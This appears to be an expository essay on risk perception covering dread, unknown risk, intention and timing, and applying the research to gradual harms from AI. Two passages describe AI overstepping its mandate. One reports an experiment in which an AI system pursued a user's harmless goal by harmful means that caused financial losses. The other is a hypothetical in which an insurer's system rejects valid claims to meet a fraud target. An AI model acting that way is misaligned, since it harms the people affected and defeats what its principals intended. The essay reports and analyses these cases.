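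Financial risk is another place to look for a version of the dread scales without deaths. Fox-Glassman and Weber cite 2005 work by Koonce, McAnally and Mercer that used the ideas of dread and unknown risk to study financial decisions. Losing money also makes a simple test case for the catastrophic scale. Suppose one bank's hidden charges take a month's pay from each of ten million savers, a few at a time, over ten years, while another bank's collapse costs 10,000 savers a month's pay each overnight. The next table gives the answers one would expect to three wordings of the scale. These are illustrative answers, not survey results.

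| Wording | Hidden charges | Bank collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Does it kill people one at a time or many at once? | No valid answer | No valid answer |
| Does it harm people one at a time or many at once? | Near 1 | Near 7 |
| How many people does it affect? | Near 7 | Much lower |

The second and third wordings are both reasonable ways to remove death from the question, but they produce opposite rankings of the two cases. The original scale combines the number of victims with whether they are harmed at the same time. A plane crash harms many people at once, but a slow, widespread harm affects many people at different times, so its ranking depends on the wording.

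Something similar seems to have happened in the ecological study. Its "impact on humans" factor reflected the number of people affected, the size of the area affected, risks to health, and relevance to the respondent's own life. Automobiles scored highest on this factor, followed by ozone depletion and air pollution. Nuclear war was not in the top ten, although it drew more negative emotion than any other item.

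### The case for dreading many deaths at once

People disagree about whether it makes sense to dread clustered deaths more than scattered ones. Critics usually call this a harmful bias. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the number of fatal road crashes rose. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, argue that the stronger fear is reasonable, because a population loses more years of life in a disaster than from a slow hazard that kills the same number.

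Their simplest example has 40 people, ten in each of four age groups. At every step, each young adult has one child, everyone moves up an age group and the oldest die, so the population stays at 40. If a disaster kills five young adults at the first step, the total drops to 35. At the next step it drops to 30, because the dead had no children, and it stays there. If a disease instead kills one young adult at each of the first five steps, the totals are 39, 37, 35, 33, 31 and then 30. Counting each step as one year, the population loses 20 more person-years to the disaster than to the disease.

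They then ran more detailed simulations. One set followed a group of 160 people for a century, after either a disaster that killed half of one age group or a hazard that killed the same number over ten years. The disaster did more damage when the victims were children or young adults. When the victims were older, the difference was smaller, shrank over time and sometimes reversed. With the size and age structure of the 2010 American population, the disaster was worse for every age group.

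The small example shows a weakness in the argument. Both populations end at 30, so the disaster does no more permanent damage than the disease. The disaster loses more person-years because all five deaths happen at the first step, while most of the deaths from the disease come later. If the disaster strikes at the third step, halfway through the disease, the difference in person-years is zero. The larger simulations also started both hazards at the same time, so they show only that early deaths lose more person-years than late ones, which is not a reason to fear deaths that happen together.

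Bodemer and colleagues also describe an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people lived in groups that rarely exceeded 100, so an event that killed that many could have wiped out everyone a person depended on. They cite a finding by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero that fear peaks for risks that kill around 100 people and does not grow for larger numbers. This finding fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, and Bodemer and colleagues call their account of where the fear comes from speculation. Both arguments depend on people dying, so we can infer little from them about harms without deaths.

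### What people choose when the numbers are in front of them

If people mind clustered deaths more than scattered ones, they should be willing to pay something to avoid the clustering. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies that tested this, using a definition that isolates the clustering from the number of deaths. Let d and d′ be the uncertain number of deaths from two risks. The first risk is more catastrophic if

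E[f(d)] ≤ E[f(d′)] for every concave function f,

where E is the expected value and a concave function is one whose slope never increases. The condition can hold only if both risks have the same expected number of deaths, and it means that the first spreads its outcomes more widely around that number. Someone who prefers the less spread-out risk is catastrophe averse, and someone who prefers the more spread-out one is catastrophe accepting.

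Their example is the American president and vice president travelling to the same ceremony. If each flight had a 10% chance of crashing, sharing a plane would mean a 90% chance that both live and a 10% chance that both die. Taking separate planes would mean an 81% chance that both live, an 18% chance that one dies and a 1% chance that both die. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way, but there can be good reasons to prefer either option. The president and vice president fly separately so that the country does not lose both at once. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a family of four, made to choose among four planes of which one is defective, should fly together, because then nobody is likely to be left bereaved.

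Rheinberger and Treich's summary of the studies on human lives has 19 rows, drawn from 16 papers. Thirteen rows report catastrophe acceptance, three report aversion and three are mixed. In one of the studies, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. Two-thirds thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and a fifth thought the single accident was worse. In a 1984 study by Slovic and others, more than 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person than of accidents that kill 300.

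Not all of the thirteen rows are good evidence about clustering. Keller and Sarin had people divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same dose, leaving each with a 10% risk of death, or give it all to 50 people, who would then face a 5% risk while the others faced 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, which is the more catastrophic option by the formal definition. But the difference in spread is tiny (a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths against 2.96), and participants' choices almost perfectly matched their views on which option was fairer, so they were surely choosing on fairness.

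Wording also strongly affects people's choices. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 600 people are at risk. When the options described deaths, 78% preferred a gamble that might kill all 600 to the certain loss of 400, but 72% preferred the certain option when equivalent options described lives saved. All these choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence of attitudes to a disaster that could kill millions. Within those limits, they are evidence against the idea that people generally want governments to give extra weight to large accidents.

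### How dread and choice come apart

Dread ratings and choice studies measure different things. People who rate nuclear power are reacting to a named hazard that is also uncontrollable, involuntary and lethal, and any of these could cause the dread. In choice studies, most of that is usually removed and people compare two sets of numbers. Dread seemed to return when a choice study included the named hazard. Itaoka and others found catastrophe aversion when the choices involved a nuclear accident, whereas Rheinberger found catastrophe acceptance when they involved road accidents. Rheinberger and Treich attribute the contrast to feelings about the two hazards.

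They also offer several reasons why people might accept clustering once they consider the numbers. One is numbing, where each additional death has less emotional effect than the one before. In Rheinberger's road safety experiment, the badness of an accident grew roughly as the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.84. An accident that kills six people therefore counts as about 4.5 accidents that kill one person each, so preventing six separate accidents seems better. Another reason is fairness, since people dislike policies that doom a few individuals to keep the rest safe. Blame may also matter, since Rheinberger's participants thought that a planner should answer for a series of small accidents but attributed rare large ones to chance.

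A low rating for catastrophic potential therefore predicts weak dread of a gradual harm better than it predicts low priority. When people see the total of many scattered losses next to the losses from a disaster, they often choose to prevent the scattered losses. But the choice studies gave participants these totals, and for a slow harm someone has to calculate them first.

In experiments with money, Friedl and others found that people would pay more to insure against a loss that struck them independently of others than against one that struck everyone together. A financial loss may be easier to bear when others share it. If so, people might seek less protection from a nonfatal harm that affects a whole population than from one that affects them individually.

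## Unknown: new, delayed and hard-to-observe effects

Slovic's 1987 map placed DNA technology and microwave ovens high on the unknown factor, and handguns and car accidents low. A gunshot injures someone immediately and visibly, and people have known for centuries what guns do. The owner of a leaking microwave oven would have had no sign of the leak, any illness might have come years later, and hardly anyone in the 1970s had owned a microwave for long.

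The next table gives Fox-Glassman and Weber's 2013 averages for six hazards on the four components their questionnaire covered. It reverses the newness scale so that a higher number always means more unknown. For perceived risk, each participant gave the least risky item a 10.

| Hazard | Delayed | Not known to those exposed | Not known to science | New | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
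| Handguns | 1.80 | 1.78 | 1.97 | 2.26 | 77 |
| Nuclear power | 4.39 | 3.59 | 2.47 | 4.27 | 64 |
| Smoking | 5.54 | 1.79 | 1.86 | 2.16 | 56 |
| X-rays | 5.74 | 3.89 | 2.32 | 3.10 | 20 |
| Vaccinations | 5.18 | 4.27 | 2.68 | 3.66 | 20 |
| Food colouring | 5.65 | 5.04 | 3.23 | 3.93 | 17 |
| Average of all 30 | 3.59 | 2.99 | 2.40 | 2.67 | 35 |

### What each component measures

Unobservable effects are missing from the table because only the longer questionnaire asked about them. The Basel Risk Norms don't cover them either, so most of the evidence on the unknown factor concerns its other four components.

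A hazard's unknown score is almost the same as its rating for how well the people exposed understand the risk, which had a loading of 0.98 on the unknown factor in 2013. People thought that mountain climbers (1.74) and gun users understood their risks well, and that people who eat coloured food did not.

Average ratings on the scale for scientific knowledge covered a much narrower range, from 1.86 for smoking to 3.23 for food colouring, all in the half of the scale that means "known". Respondents were also guessing what scientists know. Gregory and Mendelsohn left the scale out of their analysis because they doubted that most people could judge this.

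The newness question is about the risks, not the technology. Vaccination dates from 1796, yet the 2013 participants rated its risks as newer than those of commercial aviation. A newly alleged side effect can make an old technology's risks seem new.

People can know about a danger even when its harm is delayed. Respondents said that smoking takes about as long to kill as food colouring does, but they thought that smokers know the danger.

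### The weak link to perceived risk

People do not generally consider unknown risks the most dangerous. In the lay ratings that Slovic and colleagues reanalysed, perceived risk had a correlation of 0.68 with dread, but only 0.24 with knowledge among those exposed, 0.24 with scientific knowledge, 0.09 with immediacy and 0.05 with familiarity.

Even this weak relationship contradicted the idea that people fear the unknown, because they rated the better-known hazards as slightly riskier. The relationships were weaker still when comparing different people's ratings of the same hazard, with average correlations between −0.09 and 0.04 for all four qualities. Nuclear power was a partial exception. People who thought that those exposed knew less about its risks rated it as somewhat riskier, so ignorance may add to the fear of something that people already dread. However, this correlation was small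 (0.24) and came from only one of the 30 hazards.

In 2013, participants rated hazards with higher unknown scores as less risky. This does not show that ignorance reassures people, because a hazard got a higher unknown score partly by being less deadly, and participants gave low risk ratings to things they thought rarely killed anyone.

The components of the unknown dimension give conflicting results in the same data. In the model that linked newness to higher perceived risk, participants also rated a hazard about 17 points riskier for each one-point increase in how well those exposed knew its risks. But newer risks were nearly always less well known to those exposed, so the two effects largely cancel out, which is compatible with Sjöberg's view that novelty matters little. Delay and scientific knowledge made no significant difference.

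Being new or poorly known may matter more to a hazard's perceived risk on the larger Basel list than it did among 30 familiar hazards. Hussain and colleagues found that their second component was significantly related to perceived risk, though less strongly than the first, which also included some of the unknown qualities.

One plausible reason that unknown ratings are generally only weakly linked to perceived risk is that respondents are asked about death, and those who don't know what a hazard does have no deaths in mind. Food colouring had the highest ratings on the list for being unknown to both groups, yet it tied for the lowest perceived risk. A high unknown score for a gradual AI harm would therefore be poor evidence that the public considers it serious.

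### How familiarity and research move a hazard

Between 1978 and 2013, the average hazard on the list moved 0.92 of a point towards "old". It moved 0.80 towards "known" for the people exposed and 0.58 for science. The average for delay hardly changed. This is what one would expect if the change came from experience, because 35 years of using a technology make it familiar but do not bring its effects forward. (The two studies also recruited different kinds of people, which could account for some of the change.)

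Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* explains that a hazard can become less unknown over time as people grow familiar with it and as research resolves scientific uncertainty. These two processes can happen at very different speeds. The National Academies point out that some harms do not become evident until decades after exposure, and that some affect only the children of the people exposed. In such cases, learning what a substance does may take a generation.

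Suppose a new food additive reaches most kitchens within five years and causes an illness that takes 20 years to develop. In the tenth year, people would rate the additive as familiar, although nobody could yet have observed the illness. They might overlook the remaining scientific uncertainty, because people seem to treat familiarity as a sign of knowledge. In 2013, the risks people considered old were usually also the ones they thought science understood (a correlation of 0.67).

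Research can also make a hazard seem *more* unknown. School and college football was already familiar, yet it rose on the unknown factor between 1978 and 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that news about concussion had taught people how little anyone knew about the long-term effects of head injuries. Pesticides and spray cans fell on the same factor, which Fox-Glassman and Weber connect with a 1996 American law on pesticides in food and with the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted the ozone-depleting gases used in spray cans. They offer these explanations as speculation, since comparing two maps cannot show what caused a shift.

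### Vaccination becomes less familiar

Vaccination seems to have become more unknown over time, whereas most technologies become less unknown as they spread. All three lay groups in *Rating the Risks* considered it relatively safe, and the League of Women Voters ranked it the least risky of the 30 items. Wong and Yang (2023) note in *Risk Perception of the COVID-19 Vaccines* that vaccination was low on both dread and unknown in the original work and higher on both in 2016. Fox-Glassman and Weber published their 2013 ratings that year.

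Such a change could have several causes. Davies (2017) describes vaccination as a victim of its own success, because people noticed the side effects more than the diseases once deadly diseases became rare in Western countries. Controversy may also have contributed. Scientific American's *In the wake of Wakefield* traces much of the fear to a study of twelve children, which hinted that a vaccine might cause autism. Vaccines do not cause autism, but the fear spread worldwide within 12 years and vaccination rates fell. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) had proposed a general framework for cases in which a risk that experts consider minor causes strong public concern. They argued that technical estimates alone could not explain the response, which also depends on psychology, social processes and culture.

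The public controversy over vaccines may have affected the 2013 ratings. Participants thought that science understood the risks of vaccination fairly well (2.68), but that the people being vaccinated did not (4.27). Fox-Glassman and Weber call this 1.59-point gap the largest on the list and connect it with the controversy. But their own averages show slightly larger gaps for food colouring (1.81), antibiotics (1.79) and pesticides (1.60), none of which had a comparable controversy. The gap may only mean that people rarely know much about substances that enter their bodies.

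Some of the apparent movement may also come from the 40-degree difference between the axes published in 1978 and 2013. If a hazard scored one standard deviation below average on both 1978 factors, rotating the axes to match those of 2013 would change its unknown score from −1 to about −0.1 and its dread score from −1 to about −1.4, even if everyone gave the same answers. The rotation could therefore explain a rise in vaccination's unknown score, but probably not a rise in its dread score. It would also lower the unknown score of a hazard that was high on both factors, as nuclear power was in 1978. The map of 81 hazards, which used differently oriented axes, already placed vaccines slightly on the unknown side, near aspirin and caffeine.

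The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise in dread, though that rise was modest. Vaccination's dread rating in 2013 was 2.57, still below the average of 2.84, and few items on the list had a lower perceived risk. Even so, a disease can return when only a minority of people fear vaccination.

The pandemic made it possible to study reactions to a vaccine that really was new. Wong and Yang report a national survey of 1,025 Americans from August 2021, about eight months after the first COVID-19 vaccines became available. People's intentions about the vaccines varied with how dreadful or unknown they thought the vaccines were. Unknown risk influenced their perceptions of risk, and through these their decisions, more noticeably than dread did.

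This conflicts with the weak link found across hazards, but Wong and Yang compared people's views of a single product that each person had to decide whether to take. Few vaccines are likely to seem catastrophic, so doubts about a new vaccine's effects could account for more of the disagreement among people. A survey taken at a single time also can't separate the effect of newness from the effect of the political argument about the vaccines at that time.

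Uncertainty can accompany acceptance as well as refusal. *The Vaccination Concerns in COVID-19 Scale (VaCCS)* describes a 35-item questionnaire tested on Australian and American residents. Unvaccinated people who scored higher on its uncertainty scale were less willing to be vaccinated, but vaccinated people who scored higher were more willing. Trust and a belief that the vaccines work predicted willingness in every sample. People's response to a poorly understood hazard may therefore depend heavily on whether they trust those responsible for it.

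### Hidden effects and disputed causes

A rating of "not known" can mean that nobody can see the effect, or that the effect is obvious but people disagree about its cause. For example, a patient cannot feel an X-ray damage a cell, so she would not notice any lasting harm for years. By contrast, the parents of a child with autism can see the condition every day, and some of them came to believe that a vaccine had caused it.

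The longer questionnaire could distinguish these cases, because people can say that an effect is easy to observe but that scientists do not understand the risk. The distinction disappears when researchers combine the two answers into one factor score.

The distinction between a hidden effect and a disputed cause matters because different evidence would settle each. A hidden effect calls for a measurement, such as a medical test that detects the damage early, while a disputed cause calls for a comparison between exposed people and similar unexposed people. Anyone who dislikes the result of that comparison can argue that the two groups differed in some other way. The public response is likely to differ too, because people with a hidden injury don't know they have been harmed, whereas people with a visible injury look for an explanation and may settle on the wrong one.

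A graduate who cannot find a junior post knows she is out of work, but she can't tell whether AI, a weak economy or her own applications are to blame. A reader who has stopped checking his chatbot's answers may not notice the effect, though he could easily name the cause if he did.

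## Threats that look intended or immoral

A graduate who does not know why she missed out on a job has nobody in particular to be angry with. Gilbert thought this lack of anger mattered a great deal. In *It's The End Of The World As We Know It*, he argued that terrorism has all four of the cues that trigger alarm and global warming has none. Two of the cues, immediacy and abruptness, concern the timing of a harm, while the other two, intention and immorality, concern whoever is behind it.

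Gilbert argues that human brains became preoccupied with other people's intentions because survival long depended on working out what others wanted and planned. For example, he says Americans worry more about anthrax, which kills almost nobody in a typical year, than about influenza, which he estimates kills 250,000 to 500,000 people a year. He adds that few people would remember the date if lightning had sent two airliners into a New York skyscraper. On immorality, he argues that feelings such as anger and disgust push people to act. Every society has moral rules about food and sex, but none has a moral rule about the chemistry of the atmosphere.

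Gilbert wrote the essay after a *Los Angeles Times* editor asked him why people weren't more upset about global warming, and he recalled that the answers came to him quickly. He offered an evolutionary story with vivid examples. The examples can't separate the effect of intention from the effects of other differences between threats. Anthrax is also less familiar than influenza and more likely to kill the people who catch it, so the dread and unknown factors could explain much of the difference in how people react to the two.

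The contrast between terrorism and global warming has the same weakness. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, lists outrage as one of several influences on the two reactions, along with short-sightedness, how easily examples come to mind, and a tendency to ignore how unlikely a frightening outcome is.

### Why the same threat alarms only some people

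The blog post *Climate Change Is Morally Repugnant* objects that Gilbert tries to explain why people are unconcerned about climate change, when many people are very concerned. If all human brains responded to the same four features and climate change lacked them, nobody would be alarmed. The post accepts that immediacy and speed may be roughly the same for everyone, but argues that whether a risk has culprits or is morally repugnant depends on a person's worldview. To an American environmentalist of the time, climate change had clear culprits, including President Bush, oil executives and the drivers of large cars.

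Part of Gilbert's claim still holds if the cues are perceptions. People might react similarly to a harm they think someone intended, even if they disagree about whether anyone did. But the theory then can't predict reactions to a particular harm until someone finds out how people see it, which may vary between groups.

The post also suggests that people may exaggerate the dangers of something they already oppose, either because this helps their cause or because they find it uncomfortable to believe that a bad thing has good effects. Either motive would produce a correlation between immorality and perceived risk, even if immorality did not make a real danger seem worse.

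### Immorality and dread

*Dispute and morality in the perception of societal risks* (Bassarak, Pfister and Böhm, 2017) added questions about right and wrong, which standard questionnaires leave out. A household sample of 418 people and a sample of 88 students rated 24 societal risks on 23 scales. The scales covered dread, unknown risk, morality (how reprehensible the risk seemed) and dispute (whether the evidence was contested and the public debate heated).

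The researchers had proposed four dimensions but found three. Dispute and unknown risk each formed a separate dimension, but morality merged with dread, meaning that people generally condemned the risks they dreaded. Yet when the researchers used all four qualities to predict how risky people thought each hazard was overall, dread and morality each strongly predicted the rating, independently of the other.

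Those two results are compatible. Suppose, for illustration, that dread and morality ratings correlated at 0.8 across the risks. They would share 64% of their variance, enough for a principal components analysis to combine them. With the other 36% unshared, people could still dread two risks equally but condemn one more, and a regression can test whether they also judge that one riskier. Bassarak and colleagues found that they did in both samples. Unknown risk and dispute added little, which agrees with the weak link between unknown ratings and perceived risk in the older data.

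A harm that kills nobody could therefore seem riskier because people find it reprehensible. But the study is correlational, so it cannot show whether disapproval comes first, as the blogger suggests it may.

### Experiments on intention

Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske avoided that problem by describing the same damage to every participant and varying only the intention behind it. *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* presents their experiments, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes them in more detail. In the first experiment, a chief executive made a bad investment that cost his employees part of their pay. Some participants read that it was a mistake, and others that he had done it deliberately to make the employees work harder for future profits. The second group thought the pay cut did more damage to the employees and their families, though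 the sum was the same.

Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes a later experiment in which people's estimates of harm could be checked against a known total. The 55 participants read about a man who diverted a river and caused a water shortage, then briefly saw an itemised list of the damage, which came to $2,862. Those who thought he had done it by accident estimated $2,753 on average. Those who thought he had done it deliberately estimated $5,120, which is 79% above the actual total.

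The overestimate persisted when the researchers paid people for accuracy. It also persisted when participants could award punitive damages separately, so they weren't simply using the total to punish him. Ames and Fiske argue that people who want to blame someone build a case against him, and they later developed more direct measures of that motive in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*. It is unclear whether the innocent cause was an accident or, as the Association describes it, a drought. If it was a drought, the two versions would differ in human involvement as well as intention. The experiment with the chief executive does not have this problem, because he caused the loss in both versions.

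Other researchers have found the same effect in different settings. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* describes a test in which judges, attorneys and a comparison group rated harms from 1 to 9. The intentional and accidental cases covered an equivalent range of damage, but all three groups rated the intentional ones as more severe, so legal training had not removed the effect. The judges and attorneys agreed with the comparison group about intentional harms but rated accidental ones as less harmful. Part of the gap can evidently come from playing down accidents.

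Good intentions can also make a harm seem smaller. *The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* describes an experiment in which perceived harm averaged 4.49 when the appropriator had bad intentions, 2.99 in the control condition, and 2.32 when the intentions were good. Companies usually present their AI products as helpful to users, and people who believe this may judge any damage to be smaller than it is.

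### Harm that someone foresees, or merely causes

Few companies want to damage anyone's career or judgement, but some may expect to do so and carry on. The philosopher Joshua Knobe studied a similar case, in which the chairman of a company approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will also harm the environment, which he doesn't care about. *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios* summarises the result. Most people judged that an agent who harmed the environment in this way did so intentionally, but they mostly didn't judge that an agent whose action helped the environment had helped it intentionally.

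The finding has held up in a large replication, though psychologists still argue about its cause. The scenario study suggests that it may depend on the details of Knobe's story, since in everyday life people associate unintended actions with bad outcomes. Still, the finding suggests that the public can call a harm intentional even when the company did not aim at it. Proof that the company knew about the harm and went ahead anyway might be enough.

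Pollution often involves little intent, because many people contribute to it without thinking. In *The perceiver's social role and a risk's causal structure*, Böhm and Pfister examined reactions to human causes in an experiment with 270 participants. Participants played a mayor, an expectant parent or an environmental activist and judged environmental risks. Some risks had natural causes and could harm people, while others had human causes and could harm either people or only nature.

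Human causes drew more blame, stronger moral emotions such as outrage, and a greater tendency towards aggression and other behaviour directed at whoever was responsible. The participant's role mattered less. Judgements of the consequences were generally stronger than moral judgements and varied less with the cause. A human cause therefore seems to change how angry people are more than how bad they expect the outcome to be. Ames and Fiske found higher estimates of damage, but they had described someone who caused the harm on purpose.

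The anger affected what people wanted to do. When participants focused on moral values, their emotions accounted for the entire effect on their preferred behaviour. This gives some support to Gilbert's view of moral feeling as a call to action, although wanting to punish a polluter is different from wanting to prevent pollution.

### Outrage when the cause is a machine

Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, compared people's reactions to discrimination by a human and by an algorithm. Participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because they received lower ratings when their applications were screened. For some participants, the screener was a human resources specialist, and for others it was a self-learning algorithm.

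In the main comparison, 770 people rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination. The average was 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. Participants also thought the algorithm was less prejudiced (59 against 75), and this difference statistically accounted for the whole gap in outrage. The researchers enlarged the sample after the first 240 people showed no significant difference, which would be a reason to doubt the result if it stood alone, but five further studies found the same gap for discrimination by race and age as well as sex. The gap was small in a broadly representative British sample, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

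An average of 61 is still a good deal of outrage, so people react less strongly when a machine discriminates, but they do react. Another of the experiments suggests what could make the reaction stronger again. All participants read about the same discrimination by a hiring algorithm. Some were told that the algorithm came from a software company with a reputation for treating women badly, and others that it came from a company run by women that paid men and women equally. The ratings below are out of 7.

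| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Moral outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialist | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Algorithm from a sexist company | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Algorithm, makers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Algorithm from an egalitarian company | 3.79 | 4.96 |

When the algorithm's programmers were sexist, it provoked as much outrage as the human did. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have been angry at the sexist company and let this affect their other answers. That possibility matters little for predicting public reactions, since people would still become angrier about a machine's output when they dislike its makers.

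People can also be angry at the company that *uses* the algorithm. Before they heard about any discrimination, participants were already angrier at a firm that screened applications by algorithm than at one that used a specialist (24 against 11 out of 100). After they heard about it, the averages were 65 and 60, which is not a reliable difference. But when 225 men judged a lawsuit for intentional discrimination, they held the firm less liable if an algorithm had done the screening (49 against 67). People may therefore be angry with a company and still doubt that it meant harm.

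Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew the most about AI showed the largest difference between their outrage at a human and their outrage at an algorithm.

### Where machines get more blame

People may judge discrimination less harshly when a machine is responsible. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) gave 5,904 Americans dozens of scenarios and told each person that either a human or a machine had acted. Participants judged humans more harshly for unfairness but machines more harshly for physical harm. Across the scenarios, they judged machines mainly by the damage done, and humans by both damage and intention.

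Participants also tended to see human actions as either highly intentional or barely intentional at all, and placed machines somewhere in between. This made it easy to forgive a person for an obvious accident and to condemn one who seemed to act on purpose, but participants did neither as fully with a machine. Because gradual harms involve no physical injury, people probably react more mildly when a machine causes them than when a person does, though few of these scenarios unfolded over years.

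Results in this area can be fragile. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes a well-known experiment by Malle and others on a runaway trolley, in which people expected a robot to sacrifice one person to save four but did not expect this of a human. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated it with 200 people and found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference.

Blame also depends on who else was involved. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews two driving experiments with conflicting results. Awad and others found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made a mistake, while Franklin and others found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human more responsible for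 a bad moral outcome when that human's teammate was an AI system rather than another person.

People can treat an AI system as the main wrongdoer when it appears to choose a harmful means itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a user gave an AI system a harmless goal and the system pursued it in a harmful way, causing financial losses. The 50 participants judged the system to be more of a cause than the user and blamed it more. They also thought it was better able to foresee the outcome (67.9, compared with 38.1 for the user).

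Most of these participants were bystanders, and victims may react differently. In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi (2026) found that members of legally protected groups responded more negatively to discrimination by an algorithm when it seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do.

### Describing AI as if it were a person

If people react more strongly to apparent motives, humanlike descriptions of AI might make its harms more alarming. Bigman and colleagues tested this with the hiring algorithm. They told some participants that it was just like a human being, with tastes and opinions of its own, and others that it was a mathematical tool. Participants rated the humanlike version as more prejudiced (60 versus 46), but outrage was 52 out of 100 in both groups. The researchers suggest that people also trust and forgive a humanlike machine more, which cancels out the extra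 anger.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic texts. The researchers edited articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions each. In one version, models "think" and "make decisions", while the other described patterns, mechanisms and companies that use algorithms. Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one of the versions. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, 815 remained.

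The questions included who was most responsible for various harms (the user, the developer or the AI system itself) and whether humans might lose control of AI. The researchers compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of humanlike language on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including those on responsibility and loss of control. For language models alone, the evidence was inconclusive on loss of control and on the AI system's own responsibility.

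Hou and colleagues included the articles about catastrophe to show that a single reading session can change people's views. The articles changed readers' confidence in safety testing and made them see AI's overall effect on society as less positive. But they did not clearly change answers about loss of control, and the evidence favoured no change in how much responsibility people gave users and developers. Because even a text that compares AI to nuclear weapons did not clearly shift those answers, the lack of a shift from a few humanlike verbs is weaker evidence than it seems that such verbs have no effect. The answers may be hard to move, or the questions may be insensitive, especially as Hou and colleagues used different questions before and after the reading. They also point out that a small effect could build up with repeated exposure.

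Neither experiment gives much reason to expect wording alone to make people angry about AI. In Bigman and colleagues' studies, participants reacted more to information about the people who made the algorithm.

### What an AI harm would need

An AI harm looks intentional only if people believe that someone or something chose it, or at least knew about it and went ahead. The same gradual harm can look intentional or not, depending on what people learn about its cause. Suppose an insurer's AI system rejects slightly more valid claims every year. Nobody has tested this case, so the predictions below are inferences from the experiments.

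| What policyholders learn | Apparent intention | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system picked up the pattern from old records and nobody noticed | Weak | Bigman and colleagues' algorithm with no description of its makers |
| Managers saw the rejections rising and left the system running | Moderate to strong | Knobe's chairman, who foresaw the harm |
| Executives asked for a system that would reject valid claims | Strong | Ames and Fiske's river diversion |
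| Executives asked for less fraud, and the system began rejecting valid claims to meet the target | Strong, but attached to the system | The AI system that chose harmful means to a harmless goal |

Immorality is a separate requirement from intent. Refusing to pay a valid claim breaks a rule that nearly everyone accepts, so policyholders could be angry even if nobody intended the refusal. A manager who deliberately leaves a junior post empty to save money breaks no such rule, even though he knows somebody will go without the job.

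Harms that build up through many small decisions tend not to look intended or immoral. HeraldNet's *Why the apathy on climate change?* makes this point about warming, which results from the decisions of countless people who don't intend the damage. The people harmed may also help cause the harm, as when a reader doesn't check a chatbot's answers because it's more convenient not to. A leaked memo could still identify a culprit years later, and people might then become angry about losses they had previously tolerated.

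## Abrupt and immediate threats, and events that act as signals

A leaked memo reaches the news on a particular day, even if the losses it explains built up over years. Gilbert's two remaining cues, immediacy (the harm comes soon) and abruptness (conditions change fast), concern timing. The table shows how they can combine in a coastal city where the sea will eventually flood the same streets in every case.

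| How the water arrives | Immediate | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| A storm breaks the sea wall tonight | Yes | Yes |
| The sea rises an inch a year, starting now | Yes | No |
| A storm breaks the sea wall in 2060 | No | Yes |
| The sea rises an inch a year, starting in 2060 | No | No |

Gilbert's account predicts the strongest reaction to tonight's storm and the weakest to a slow sea-level rise that starts in 2060. He does not rank the other two cases. A gradual AI harm is most like the sea already rising by an inch a year. Some of the damage may be happening now, but no day is much worse than the day before.

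### Harm that comes soon

In *It's The End Of The World As We Know It*, Gilbert notes that people duck within milliseconds when a baseball flies towards them. The ability to act on dangers that have not yet arrived evolved much more recently, and he compares it to software still in testing. It works to some extent, since people floss their teeth and save for retirement. But he thinks it is too weak to make them respond to a threat to their future as they would to one they face that afternoon.

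One objection is that climate change is already hurting people. Ailsa Chang raised it during the 2019 climate talks in Madrid, in an NPR interview with Gilbert published by Spokane Public Radio. She mentioned farmers with ruined crops and people in regions where the weather is getting more extreme. Gilbert replied that these people are "up in arms", as his theory predicts, but are still a small minority.

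The reply is reasonable, but he cited no survey to support it. A farmer who loses a crop also has a personal loss he can see and price, so his anger may have little to do with timing. A better test would compare people who expect the same loss at different dates.

Chang also brought up Greta Thunberg, the teenage activist, who had accused older generations of betraying the young. Gilbert agreed that the accusation was effective, because it made climate change a moral offence. If he is right, a distant harm can still alarm people when it has one of the other cues.

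### Two meanings of delay

Delay raises a hazard's unknown score, yet Gilbert argues that it keeps people calm. These claims conflict partly because they measure delay from different starting points. The psychometric questionnaire asks how soon death or injury follows exposure, whereas Gilbert counts from today. An asteroid due in forty years would kill people at once when it hit, so it would count as immediate on the questionnaire but distant for Gilbert. The 2013 participants rated the effects of smoking as delayed, but someone who has smoked for forty years may fall ill this week, which would be immediate by Gilbert's measure.

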